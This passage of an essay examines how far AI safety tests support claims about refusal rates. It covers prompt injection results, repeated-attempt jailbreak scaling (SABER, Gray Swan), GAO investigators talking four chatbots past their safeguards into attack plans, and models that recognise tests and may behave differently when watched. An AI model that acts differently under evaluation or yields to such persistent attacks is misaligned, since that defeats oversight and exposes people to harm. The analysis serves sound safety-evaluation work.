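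The two results are compatible. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, explains that the commissioned test measured resistance to attacks written in advance, while Rehberger designed his for this particular target. The 4 percent bound applies to scenarios from the same source as the 72, and an attack that a specialist builds to defeat the system is not a random draw from that source. Rehberger's 60 to 80 percent does not estimate how often attacks in general succeed either, since researchers normally publish the attack that worked. It does show that an average over scenarios is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do, because someone who finds one reliable attack can reuse it.

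Anthropic's article contains two more measurements of auto mode. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands and the automatic check caught 89 percent. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The check missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

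| What auto mode faced | Result |
|---|---|
| 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten runs each | 0% succeeded |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after strengthening | 7% got past the check |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the coding study | 11% got past the check |
| Rehberger's targeted attack, five runs per configuration | 60% to 80% succeeded |

The figures for synthetic attacks and dangerous commands measure the check alone, while the other two measure the model and its safeguards together. Anthropic warns against taking the 7 percent as the miss rate on real traffic, and the same caution applies to the 0 percent.

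### Models that recognize a test

Hempel's 1968 article defines a "fleagaroo jump" as a jump that is either made by a flea and examined before the year 2000, or made by a kangaroo and not examined before then. Anyone collecting data on these jumps before 2000 would see only fleas. If 90 percent of the observed jumps were shorter than a foot, that would not support the claim that 90 percent of all fleagaroo jumps are that short, because the rest are kangaroo jumps.

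"Harmful requests sent to this model" would be a class of the same kind if the model behaved differently in tests than in use. Every observation before release would come from the tests. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, makes this a practical concern.

On September 9, 2026, six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a note cautioning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The note says readers should weigh that absence alongside the failures that remain, the findings on evaluation awareness, and the limits of monitoring. This caution applies to several tests in the card in which no failures were observed. In one, OpenAI planted vulnerable services outside the assigned task in very hard hacking challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them 55.4 percent of the time,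 and Astra never did. OpenAI points out that the test involved only two planted services, so it gives limited evidence about other tasks.

To forecast how the rate of misbehavior in coding work would change from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept the earlier conversation in each task and had Astra produce a new final turn. Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of the replays. The rate in replays with GPT-5.6 Sol was 2.8 percent. In the original traffic it was 0.76 percent, but that traffic came from several models, so part of the difference from Astra's rate may be due to the model rather than the replay.

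Apollo Research found much higher rates in its own tests of Astra: 41.1 percent on one reasoning setting and 50.6 percent on the highest. Because of these rates and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

These figures count only what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that part of the report for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the report alone, so their review does not independently measure how common awareness is.

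Anthropic also looks for test awareness with tools that read a model's internal states. In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, this internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) discusses these results in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

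A test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that suspects it is being tested might refuse more often than it would in real use. It might also behave worse because it thinks nothing in its environment is real. The UK AI Security Institute could not tell how far such beliefs explained Astra's malicious actions.

If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, test trials and real requests are not exchangeable. Suppose the model fails on exactly one of two similar harmful requests, one from a test and one from a user. Under exchangeability, the failure is equally likely to be on either request. If the model is more careful in tests, the failure is more likely to be on the user's request. The test trials can still be exchangeable with one another, so their counts would look normal.

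The size of the effect depends on how often the model recognizes a test. Let a be the share of test trials in which it does, r its failure rate in those trials, and u its failure rate in all others. Then

failure rate in the test = a × r + (1 − a) × u

If the model recognizes half the test trials and never fails in them, but fails 2 percent of the time otherwise, its failure rate in the test is 1 percent. Real users face a rate of nearly 2 percent, because the model rarely mistakes them for testers. To support a 99 percent claim about use, the tester would need 598 clean trials instead of 299, as with a grader that misses half the failures. If the model recognized 90 percent of the trials, the tester would need 2,995. If it recognized all of them, no number of clean trials would be enough.

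Leaving out the trials in which a model mentions a test is a partial remedy. When OpenAI did this with its replays, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol, so openly stated awareness is less likely to explain Astra's better result. But a model can recognize a test without saying so, and researchers at Anthropic caution that selecting transcripts without such remarks is far from enough.

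### Prompts from real traffic

The most direct way to make test requests resemble real ones is to draw them at random from real use. A random sample has the right mix of topics, languages and phrasings even if nobody knows what that mix is. Because the prompts are real, they also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

A prompt set taken from real traffic may not be a random sample of it. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from conversations representative of difficult examples in production data, focusing on cases that its existing models handled badly. It states that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but a model is likely to fail much more often on it than in use.

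OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks comes closer to a random sample. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 responses, or 0.063 percent, for serious misbehavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It flagged 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, or 0.135 percent. If the tasks are independent, the 95 percent interval for Astra's rate is about 0.04 to 0.09 percent.

That interval still covers only a narrow class of tasks. They came from OpenAI's own employees, and the company says the results don't directly measure safety for outside customers. It could use only tasks whose files and conversation it could reconstruct, and another language model simulated the responses from tools. When a judge had to pick the real response from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the simulations were perfect.

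Privacy also restricts the sample. When Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions, it used only accounts that had agreed to share their data, and those users may differ from the rest. It also looked only at sessions its safety systems had already flagged. Among these flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The rates among all sessions could be far lower.

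For refusals, the main difficulty is that most traffic is harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a developer has to sample about 299,000 requests to find 299 harmful ones. A classifier can search for them, but it will tend to miss the best-disguised requests, which may be the ones the model most often fails to refuse.

Old traffic also can't include what users will try as they adapt to a new model. A replay keeps the earlier part of each conversation fixed, so it leaves out how a user would have responded to the new model's earlier answers.

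### New versions and outside indexes

A measured rate applies only to the version of the system that was tested, so a developer has to test again when the model or its safeguards change. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results on August 7, OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review, which Anthropic noted could change the results.

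Using the same test on each version keeps the comparison fair, but the prompts become less informative as they get older. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks consists of prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Those models do badly on the set by design, and a new model can do well because it resists old attacks. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used to produce training data.

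Apollo Research used a similar safeguard in its work on auto mode. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, and after Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. A developer who retested only the previously missed attacks would not have found those new misses.

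An outside index can apply the same tests to many companies' models. The testing company Artificial Analysis launched one, its Safety Index, on December 1, 2026. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

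This makes it easier to compare models, since no developer chooses the prompts or the scoring for its own product. But a reader can't convert the score into a failure rate. If refusals had two thirds of the weight, a model that refused 99 percent of harmful requests and answered 90 percent of harmless ones would score 96. A model with 96 percent on both would get the same score, although it would comply with harmful requests four times as often.

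The first version of the index also deliberately covers only harms that almost everybody condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgment. Models may refuse requests involving these harms more reliably than borderline ones. Developers can also study the public evaluations, or train on them by accident, which could raise a model's score without making it safer with new requests.

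The test settings also matter. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to estimate what a motivated person could get from each model. But a company that adds its own filter to an open-weight model, or its own system prompt to a proprietary one, is using a different system and needs to test that system.

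## From a rate per request to failures among many requests

A model that satisfies a 99 percent claim can still give harmful help thousands of times if enough people ask for it. With a failure rate θ and N harmful requests, the expected number of failures is

N × θ

Claude Fable 5.1's observed failure rate on claude.ai was 0.47 percent. At that rate, a million harmful requests would produce about 4,700 failures. A model that only just met a 99 percent refusal claim would produce 10,000.

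If the requests are independent, chance alone would rarely put the number of failures more than about 135 away from the expected 4,700. Uncertainty about θ matters much more, because Anthropic's margin of ±0.08 percentage points corresponds to ±800 failures per million requests, or about ±1,600 if the 0.08 is a standard error and we want a 95 percent range. The forecast also assumes that the million requests resemble the test prompts, and it leaves out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production.

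### The chance of at least one failure

For some harms, one failure is enough to matter. The model gets through N independent requests without a failure with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ

| Requests | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.0047 | θ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 38% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 76% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.1% | 63% |

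At a failure rate of 1 percent, 69 independent attempts give an even chance of getting harmful help at least once, and 299 give a 95 percent chance. This is why the zero-failure test needs 299 trials.

Of the two formulas, only the one for the chance of at least one failure assumes that requests are independent. The expected number of failures is N × θ either way. Suppose a safeguard never fails except on one day in 100, when a fault switches it off and every harmful request gets through. The average failure rate is 1 percent, so a million requests spread over a long period would produce about 10,000 failures. But someone who makes 20 attempts on a randomly chosen day has only a 1 percent chance of getting any through, because all 20 succeed or fail together. The formula for independent attempts would put that chance at 18 percent.

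### When each request has its own rate

Requests differ in how easily they get past a model, so repeated attempts at the same request are not independent draws from one overall rate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this fact to predict the share of requests for which at least one of an attacker's N attempts gets harmful help. Their method, SABER, gives each harmful request its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta(α, β) distribution, as in the hierarchical models described earlier. Once a request's rate is fixed, the method treats attempts at it as independent.

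It is easier to work out the share of requests that withstand all N attempts:

1. The average failure rate is α/(α + β), so the share that withstands the first attempt is β/(α + β).
2. The requests that withstood it tend to have lower failure rates. By the usual updating rule, their rates follow Beta(α, β + 1), and the share of them that withstands a second attempt is (β + 1)/(α + β + 1).
3. Each further refusal adds one more to the second number. The share that withstands all N attempts is the product of N such fractions.
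4. After j refusals, the next fraction is 1 − α/(α + β + j), which is close to 1 − α/j when j is large. Multiplying these fractions from attempt N to attempt 2N gives about 2^(−α), however large N is.

Each doubling of the number of attempts therefore multiplies the share of requests still holding out by the same factor. That is a *power law*:

share that withstands N attempts ≈ C × N^(−α)

The constant C is Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests that the model complies with at least once is 1 minus the share it refuses every time.

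If every request had the same failure rate, the share of requests that had not yet produced a failure would shrink by a fixed factor with each attempt, rather than with each doubling of the number of attempts. The difference becomes very large as attempts accumulate. The next table compares three systems that all have an average failure rate of 1 percent.

| Attempts at each request | All requests have a rate of 1% | Rates follow Beta(0.1, 9.9) | One request in 100 always fails, the rest never |
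|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 11% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 37% | 1% |

The entries are the share of requests that get harmful help at least once. (For 100 attempts with Beta(0.1, 9.9), the exact product gives 21.7 percent and the power law gives 21.0 percent.)

In the middle system, about two thirds of the requests have failure rates below one in 1,000. Only about 9 percent have rates above 3 percent, yet these produce nearly 80 percent of the failures. The system will usually refuse any one attempt at such a request, but someone who tries 100 times has at least a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

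A test that runs each prompt once cannot distinguish these systems, since each fails in 1 percent of trials. An attacker who doesn't care which harmful answer he gets, and who tries 100 different requests chosen at random once each, has a 63 percent chance of at least one success against all three. The systems differ when somebody wants one particular answer and keeps asking for it. Repeated attempts nearly always succeed eventually if every request has the same failure rate. If failures are concentrated in a few requests, repetition usually gets nowhere for a long time, though the few people who make one of those requests succeed quickly.

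For a given average failure rate θ, the share of requests with at least one failure in N attempts is highest when all requests have the same rate, as long as the attempts at each request are independent given its rate. The formula 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ is therefore an upper limit on that share, and θ itself is a lower limit.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They used three automated attack programs against two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and had two graders judge the results. For each of the 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, they made 100 attempts per request, predicted the share of requests the model would comply with at least once within 1,000 attempts, and compared the prediction with an actual run of that length.

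The version that worked best starts from the share of requests that withstood all 100 attempts and uses the beta distribution only to extend the curve. Suppose that share is 30 percent and α is 0.3. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5, so SABER predicts that 15 percent of requests will withstand 1,000 attempts.

The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. Its weakness is easy to see: if a request withstood 100 attempts, its observed failure rate is zero, so the method predicts that it will withstand any number. Here are four of the 12 results:

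| Attack program | Model | Grader | Actual share within 1,000 attempts | SABER | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Text Augmentation | GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Text Augmentation | GPT-4.1 mini | LLM classifier | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | LLM classifier | 92.7% | 90.6% | 73.3% |

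The third row shows SABER's largest error. Its predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, which is dangerous in a safety estimate because it understates the risk. In the study by Broadwater and Broadwater, the beta distribution also predicted too few eventual failures for Gemma.

Even shorter tests sometimes gave accurate predictions. From ten attempts per request, SABER predicted that Jailbreak-R1 would get GPT-4.1 mini to comply with 93.05 percent of requests within 50 attempts, and the true figure was 93.3 percent. SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. For Text Augmentation against Llama, it predicted that reaching 95 percent of requests would take 466 attempts per request, and the actual number was 484. For Jailbreak-R1 against the same model, it predicted about 382, and the actual number was 320.

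The experiments also show that a ranking based on one attempt may not hold after more attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often than Text Augmentation on the first try, but Text Augmentation had overtaken it by 15 attempts and led by 17 points after 1,000. The ranking of two models with published failure rates of 0.5 and 1 percent could reverse in the same way. If the first model's failures are spread thinly over all requests and the second's come from a few, the first is better when people ask once but worse when they keep trying.

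I would be careful about applying SABER to a model with a claimed refusal rate of 99 percent. Both models in the study are old, and in every combination the attacks succeeded on at least 72 percent of the requests within 1,000 attempts. A model that almost never fails would produce only a handful of failures in a short test, too few to estimate α well. Feng and colleagues also note that the fitted values apply to the chosen requests and may change with a different set.

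Like the smooth priors discussed earlier, the beta distribution gives no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, so it predicts that every request will eventually succeed if repeated enough times. If some requests never succeed, the actual share that have succeeded at least once will level off below 100%. A hundred refusals can't show whether a request's rate is zero or one in 100,000, but a prediction for a million attempts would depend heavily on which it is.

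Grading errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 0.5 percent of safe responses, and its errors are independent, it has a 99.3 percent chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 safe responses to the same request. The request would then count as one the model complied with. For Text Augmentation against Llama, the share of requests counted this way was 97.6 percent with one grader and 88.0 percent with the other. Part of such a high figure could be false alarms. SABER predicts what the grader will report, so neither accurate predictions nor more attempts would reveal these errors.

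### Counting attempts

An attack success rate means little unless the tester states how many attempts were allowed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, reports the "chance of a break within one attempt" for its benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. A break is a successful jailbreak. The table adds the upper limit for 20 attempts from the formula above. The true figure for 20 attempts lies between the two columns if attempts at each request are independent given that request's success rate.

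| Model (November 2026) | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, at most in 20 | Biological, one attempt | Biological, at most in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 25% | 2.9% | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 37% | 3.3% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 69% | 6.2% | 72% |

These rates come from deliberate jailbreaks, so they don't contradict a claimed 99 percent refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests. But they show how much a one-attempt rate leaves uncertain about repeated attempts. For Astra on biological weapons, at least one of 20 attempts could succeed for anywhere from 3 to 44 percent of requests. Publishing a second figure, for 20 or 100 attempts, would narrow that range.

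Gray Swan also runs the Arena, a series of public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models for prizes. In the challenge held from November 16 to 27, 2026, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An attempt is a single user message, whereas the benchmarks include attacks that take several. A per-message rate will usually be lower than a per-conversation rate for the same attack, because each message before the break counts as an unsuccessful attempt.

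Overall, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8 percent. If each message had an independent 2.8 percent chance, anyone who sent 100 would have had about a 94 percent chance of at least one break. Participants averaged about 1,260 messages, yet only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, got a break. Those who did averaged 133 each. Some of the others may have sent only a few messages and given up, but skill and the reuse of working attacks probably explain much of the concentration. Success depends on the attacker as well as the request, and the 2.8 percent rate doesn't describe the typical participant or the successful one.

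### Four covert tests

The formula assumes independent attempts, which is even less accurate when an attacker changes his approach after each refusal. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried this in spring 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, reports that all four eventually produced feasible information for planning an attack. Two did so in a scenario about an explosive device and two in a scenario about the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours.

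GAO reports that the safeguards responded with denials, removal of information and account suspensions, but that its investigators got around these with common techniques. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), the investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. Their prepared prompts failed on all four platforms, and they then improvised follow-ups based on the answers. They had decided to stop when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it.

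Brinsa also describes a letter in which OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy expectations. By that count, 99.1 percent of the responses were acceptable, yet the investigators still obtained what they were seeking. Even if each response had only an independent 1 percent chance of failure, a set of 325 would contain at least one failure 96 percent of the time.

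The 325 responses aren't a suitable sample for estimating θ, though, because the investigators chose each message in light of earlier answers, and a test that stops at what the investigators consider a failure will always end with one. Some of the requests may also have looked harmless individually. A grader who reads one response at a time can pass nearly all of them even if the whole conversation supplies a usable plan. For a claim about persistent users, it is better to grade the whole conversation.

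One example per platform still shows that such failures were possible, and GAO checked the examples through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The finding is serious even though, as GAO notes, the information was not new, because the platforms assembled it into plans within hours rather than weeks or months.

The tests provide much less information about how often this would happen. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned the platforms to scenarios and ran the experiment once per platform. One success in one test gives a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval of 2.5 to 100 percent for that platform's rate. Pooling all four tests narrows the interval to 40 to 100 percent, but this assumes that the four platforms and two scenarios are interchangeable. Even then, the interval applies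 to repeated tests by similar investigators with similar time and determination. It does not estimate the failure rate for a single request, or for the people who actually send harmful requests.

The results also cannot be used to rank the companies, because GAO did not disclose which platform produced which plan, each platform faced only one scenario, and all four gave the same outcome. The companies told GAO that they have improved their models and safeguards since the tests. Checking whether those changes worked would require enough new conversations with the current versions to distinguish a lower success rate from luck. If the true success rate were 50 percent per test on all four platforms, four new tests would still produce no plans about 6 percent of the time.

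## Failures too rare to count

For requests about weapons that could kill thousands of people, a refusal rate of 99 percent is far too low. If people make 10,000 such requests a year, a model that just meets a 99 percent claim will help with about 100 of them. A developer might aim for a failure rate θ of one in a million. By the usual sample-size formula, a zero-failure test for that rate takes about three million trials, and a test that allows one failure takes about 4.7 million. If an expert has to write each prompt, at the $20 apiece assumed earlier, the zero-failure test costs about $60 million.

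### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A flight-critical component of a commercial aircraft should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need three billion ten-hour runs without a failure. That would take one test computer 3.4 million years, or 10,000 computers more than 300 years.

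In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods can't measure reliability at this level. They also rejected reliability growth models as a shortcut. These models fit a curve to the failures that programmers find and fix, then extend it into the future, but they still need far too much testing.

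The other shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, and it depends on those versions failing independently. If two versions each fail one time in 1,000, independence means they fail together only one time in a million, and testing each version takes only about 3,000 trials. Butler and Finelli objected that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low rates. Showing that two versions fail together no more than once in a million runs takes three million trials, as many as testing the pair directly.

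AI developers face the same difficulty when they put a filter behind a model. Suppose the model fails on one harmful request in 1,000, and the filter misses one harmful response in 1,000. If a disguise that fools the model also fools the filter half the time, both fail on one harmful request in 2,000. That is 500 times the rate of one in a million expected if the failures were independent.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by Bayesian reasoning. Someone who knew little about a system beforehand and has watched it run for a year without failure should give it only about even odds of running another year without one. The rule of succession gives the same odds for refusals. Without strong prior evidence, a claim about a billion hours therefore needs about a billion hours of observation. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls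 the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. Human driving in the United States resulted in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million, the number of miles a fleet must drive without a death to show, at the 95 percent level, that it is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

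A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, it would take about 435 million miles to show the same level of safety with the same confidence. Kalra and Paddock found that some safety claims would take hundreds of billions of miles to support, and concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release.

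Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost the distance in RAND's estimate, but it doesn't support RAND's claim about deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Even with no deaths, the 95 percent upper bound on its death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the national rate for human drivers. That national rate also includes freeways and rural roads, which Waymo's analysis of city surface streets does not.

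The same miles do support claims about more common crashes. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

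Human drivers would have had so many injury crashes over this distance that chance can't explain the difference, even in the last row. The count of three in that row has a 95 percent interval of 0.6 to 8.8, and 8.8 is still 85 percent below the 58 crashes expected of human drivers.

Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths. But a rare fault that usually killed someone could go unnoticed in these figures, just as a low failure rate on everyday harmful requests could hide a weakness on weapons requests. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo also combines miles from many software releases, whereas RAND's calculation assumes the system stays the same.

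In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini's view that RAND's conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence. Waymo also uses other evidence, including a study in which it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Simulations like this let researchers study many rare events without waiting for them to happen, but they cover only the kinds of crash that human drivers have already had.

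### What a clean benchmark can show

Kaur calculates how much a clean benchmark can change the odds between two hypotheses: a worrying failure rate, and a rate half as high. If w is the worrying rate, n clean trials multiply the odds of the lower rate by

[(1 − w/2) / (1 − w)]ⁿ

The next table applies this to AdvBench, with its 520 prompts, and compares a clean run with a run that has one failure.

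| Worrying rate | After 520 clean trials | After one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times the odds of the lower rate | 6.8 times the odds of the lower rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times the odds of the lower rate | 1.5 times the odds of the worrying rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times the odds of the lower rate | 1.95 times the odds of the worrying rate |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 times the odds of the lower rate | 1.99 times the odds of the worrying rate |

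In the top row, even a run with one failure is reassuring, because a model with the worrying rate would fail about five times. In the bottom row, a run with no failures does almost nothing to separate the two hypotheses, because it is likely under both, and a single failure would be far stronger evidence than 520 refusals.

When the worrying rate w is small, doubling the odds takes about 1.4/w clean trials. Kaur proves that a developer who can run at most 100,000 trials can't double the odds if w is below about one in 72,000, even if every trial is clean. Kaur argues that developers in this position should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other evidence, but doesn't say which harms fall below the limit, because nobody has good estimates of their rates.

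The proof assumes approximately independent trials and a fixed standard for what counts as a failure. It also depends on comparing w with half of w, which are hard to tell apart. Comparing w with a rate of practically zero would halve the number of trials, but for a failure rate of one in a million, doubling the odds would still take about 693,000 trials. A stricter grader can move a test above the limit by counting milder, more common failures, but the result then describes those milder failures.

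Kaur applied this reasoning to eight public evaluation suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough for a run with no failures to support a 99 percent claim, and none is large enough for 99.9 percent. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 73 percent chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT. A model that fails once in 100,000 trials has a 98 percent chance of passing every prompt in the largest suite. Kaur used only the size of each suite and assumed the failure rates, and so did not evaluate the prompts themselves. XSTest measures over-refusal and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so neither tests refusals of harmful requests.

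Skilled testers who adapt to the model's answers can do much better, but only if their method succeeds more often against dangerous models than against acceptable ones. Suppose a red-teaming campaign breaks 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in 1,000.

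If the campaign also breaks 85 percent of acceptable models, one unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by only 1.5. Five such failures together provide less evidence than one failure of the better kind of campaign. If the campaign breaks acceptable and unacceptable models equally often, its failure provides no evidence. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, but they show why a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a test informative.

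To learn how often a campaign breaks dangerous models, testers can try it on a model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never publish the resulting success rate. A whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each in response to the last answer. Repeating the trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed.

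### Starting from partial confidence

A developer usually knows something about a system before testing it, but can rarely justify a complete prior over θ. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only partial prior knowledge. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), the assessor makes one statement, such as "I am 90 percent confident that θ is at most 0.0001". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the final claim the lowest posterior probability. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which also covers the method, notes that assessors can justify this kind of partial knowledge more easily than a complete prior.

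Suppose the developer wants to claim that θ is at most 0.001. If no trial fails, the least favorable prior has only two points:

- It puts the 90 percent at exactly 0.0001. Any lower rate would make a clean run more probable and so help the claim.
- It puts the other 10 percent just above 0.001. A rate between 0.0001 and 0.001 would satisfy the claim, and clean trials would quickly make a much higher rate improbable.

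The prior odds of the claim are therefore 9 to 1, and each clean trial multiplies them by 0.9999/0.999. To reach 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1, the developer needs

9 × (0.9999/0.999)ⁿ ≥ 19

which gives n = 830, compared with 2,995 for a test without a prior. The saving comes almost entirely from the 90 percent, because the 830 trials only multiply the odds by about 2.1.

| Prior confidence that θ is at most 0.0001 | Clean trials needed | Confidence in the claim after 830 clean trials |
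|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 19% |
| 50% | 3,270 | 68% |
| 80% | 1,731 | 89% |
| 90% | 830 | 95% |
| 95% | 0 | 98% |

The method requires more trials than a test without a prior if the developer's prior confidence is below about 56 percent. At 95 percent it requires none, because the developer is already confident enough in the claim. An outsider should therefore examine the reasons for the 90 percent prior at least as carefully as the 830 trials.

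Zhao and colleagues found the same sensitivity for driverless cars. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as they are, while one who is only 10 percent confident needs 476 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the necessary testing to a feasible level.

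In a car, that confidence could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Language models have few such backups. The filter behind a model is often another trained model whose error rates developers know mainly from testing, so it can't supply confidence in the same way.

One failure during the test changes the least favorable prior. A failure is least probable when θ is lowest, so the prior now puts the 90 percent at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. If that rate is one in a million, the developer needs about 7,660 trials with one failure, compared with about 4,740 for a test that uses no prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extends the method to assessors who are unsure whether trials are independent by including their confidence that one failure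 makes the next more or less likely.

The method also can't support a bound lower than the one in the original statement. Someone who starts out 90 percent confident that θ is at most 0.0001 will never reach 95 percent confidence that it is at most 0.00001, however many trials they run without a failure, because the least favorable prior puts that 90 percent at 0.0001. Supporting a one-in-a-million bound requires initial confidence in an even lower one. Someone who starts out 90 percent confident that θ is at most one in ten million still needs about 830,000 trials without a failure to reach 95 percent confidence that it is at most one in a million.

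### Measuring how close each prompt comes to failure

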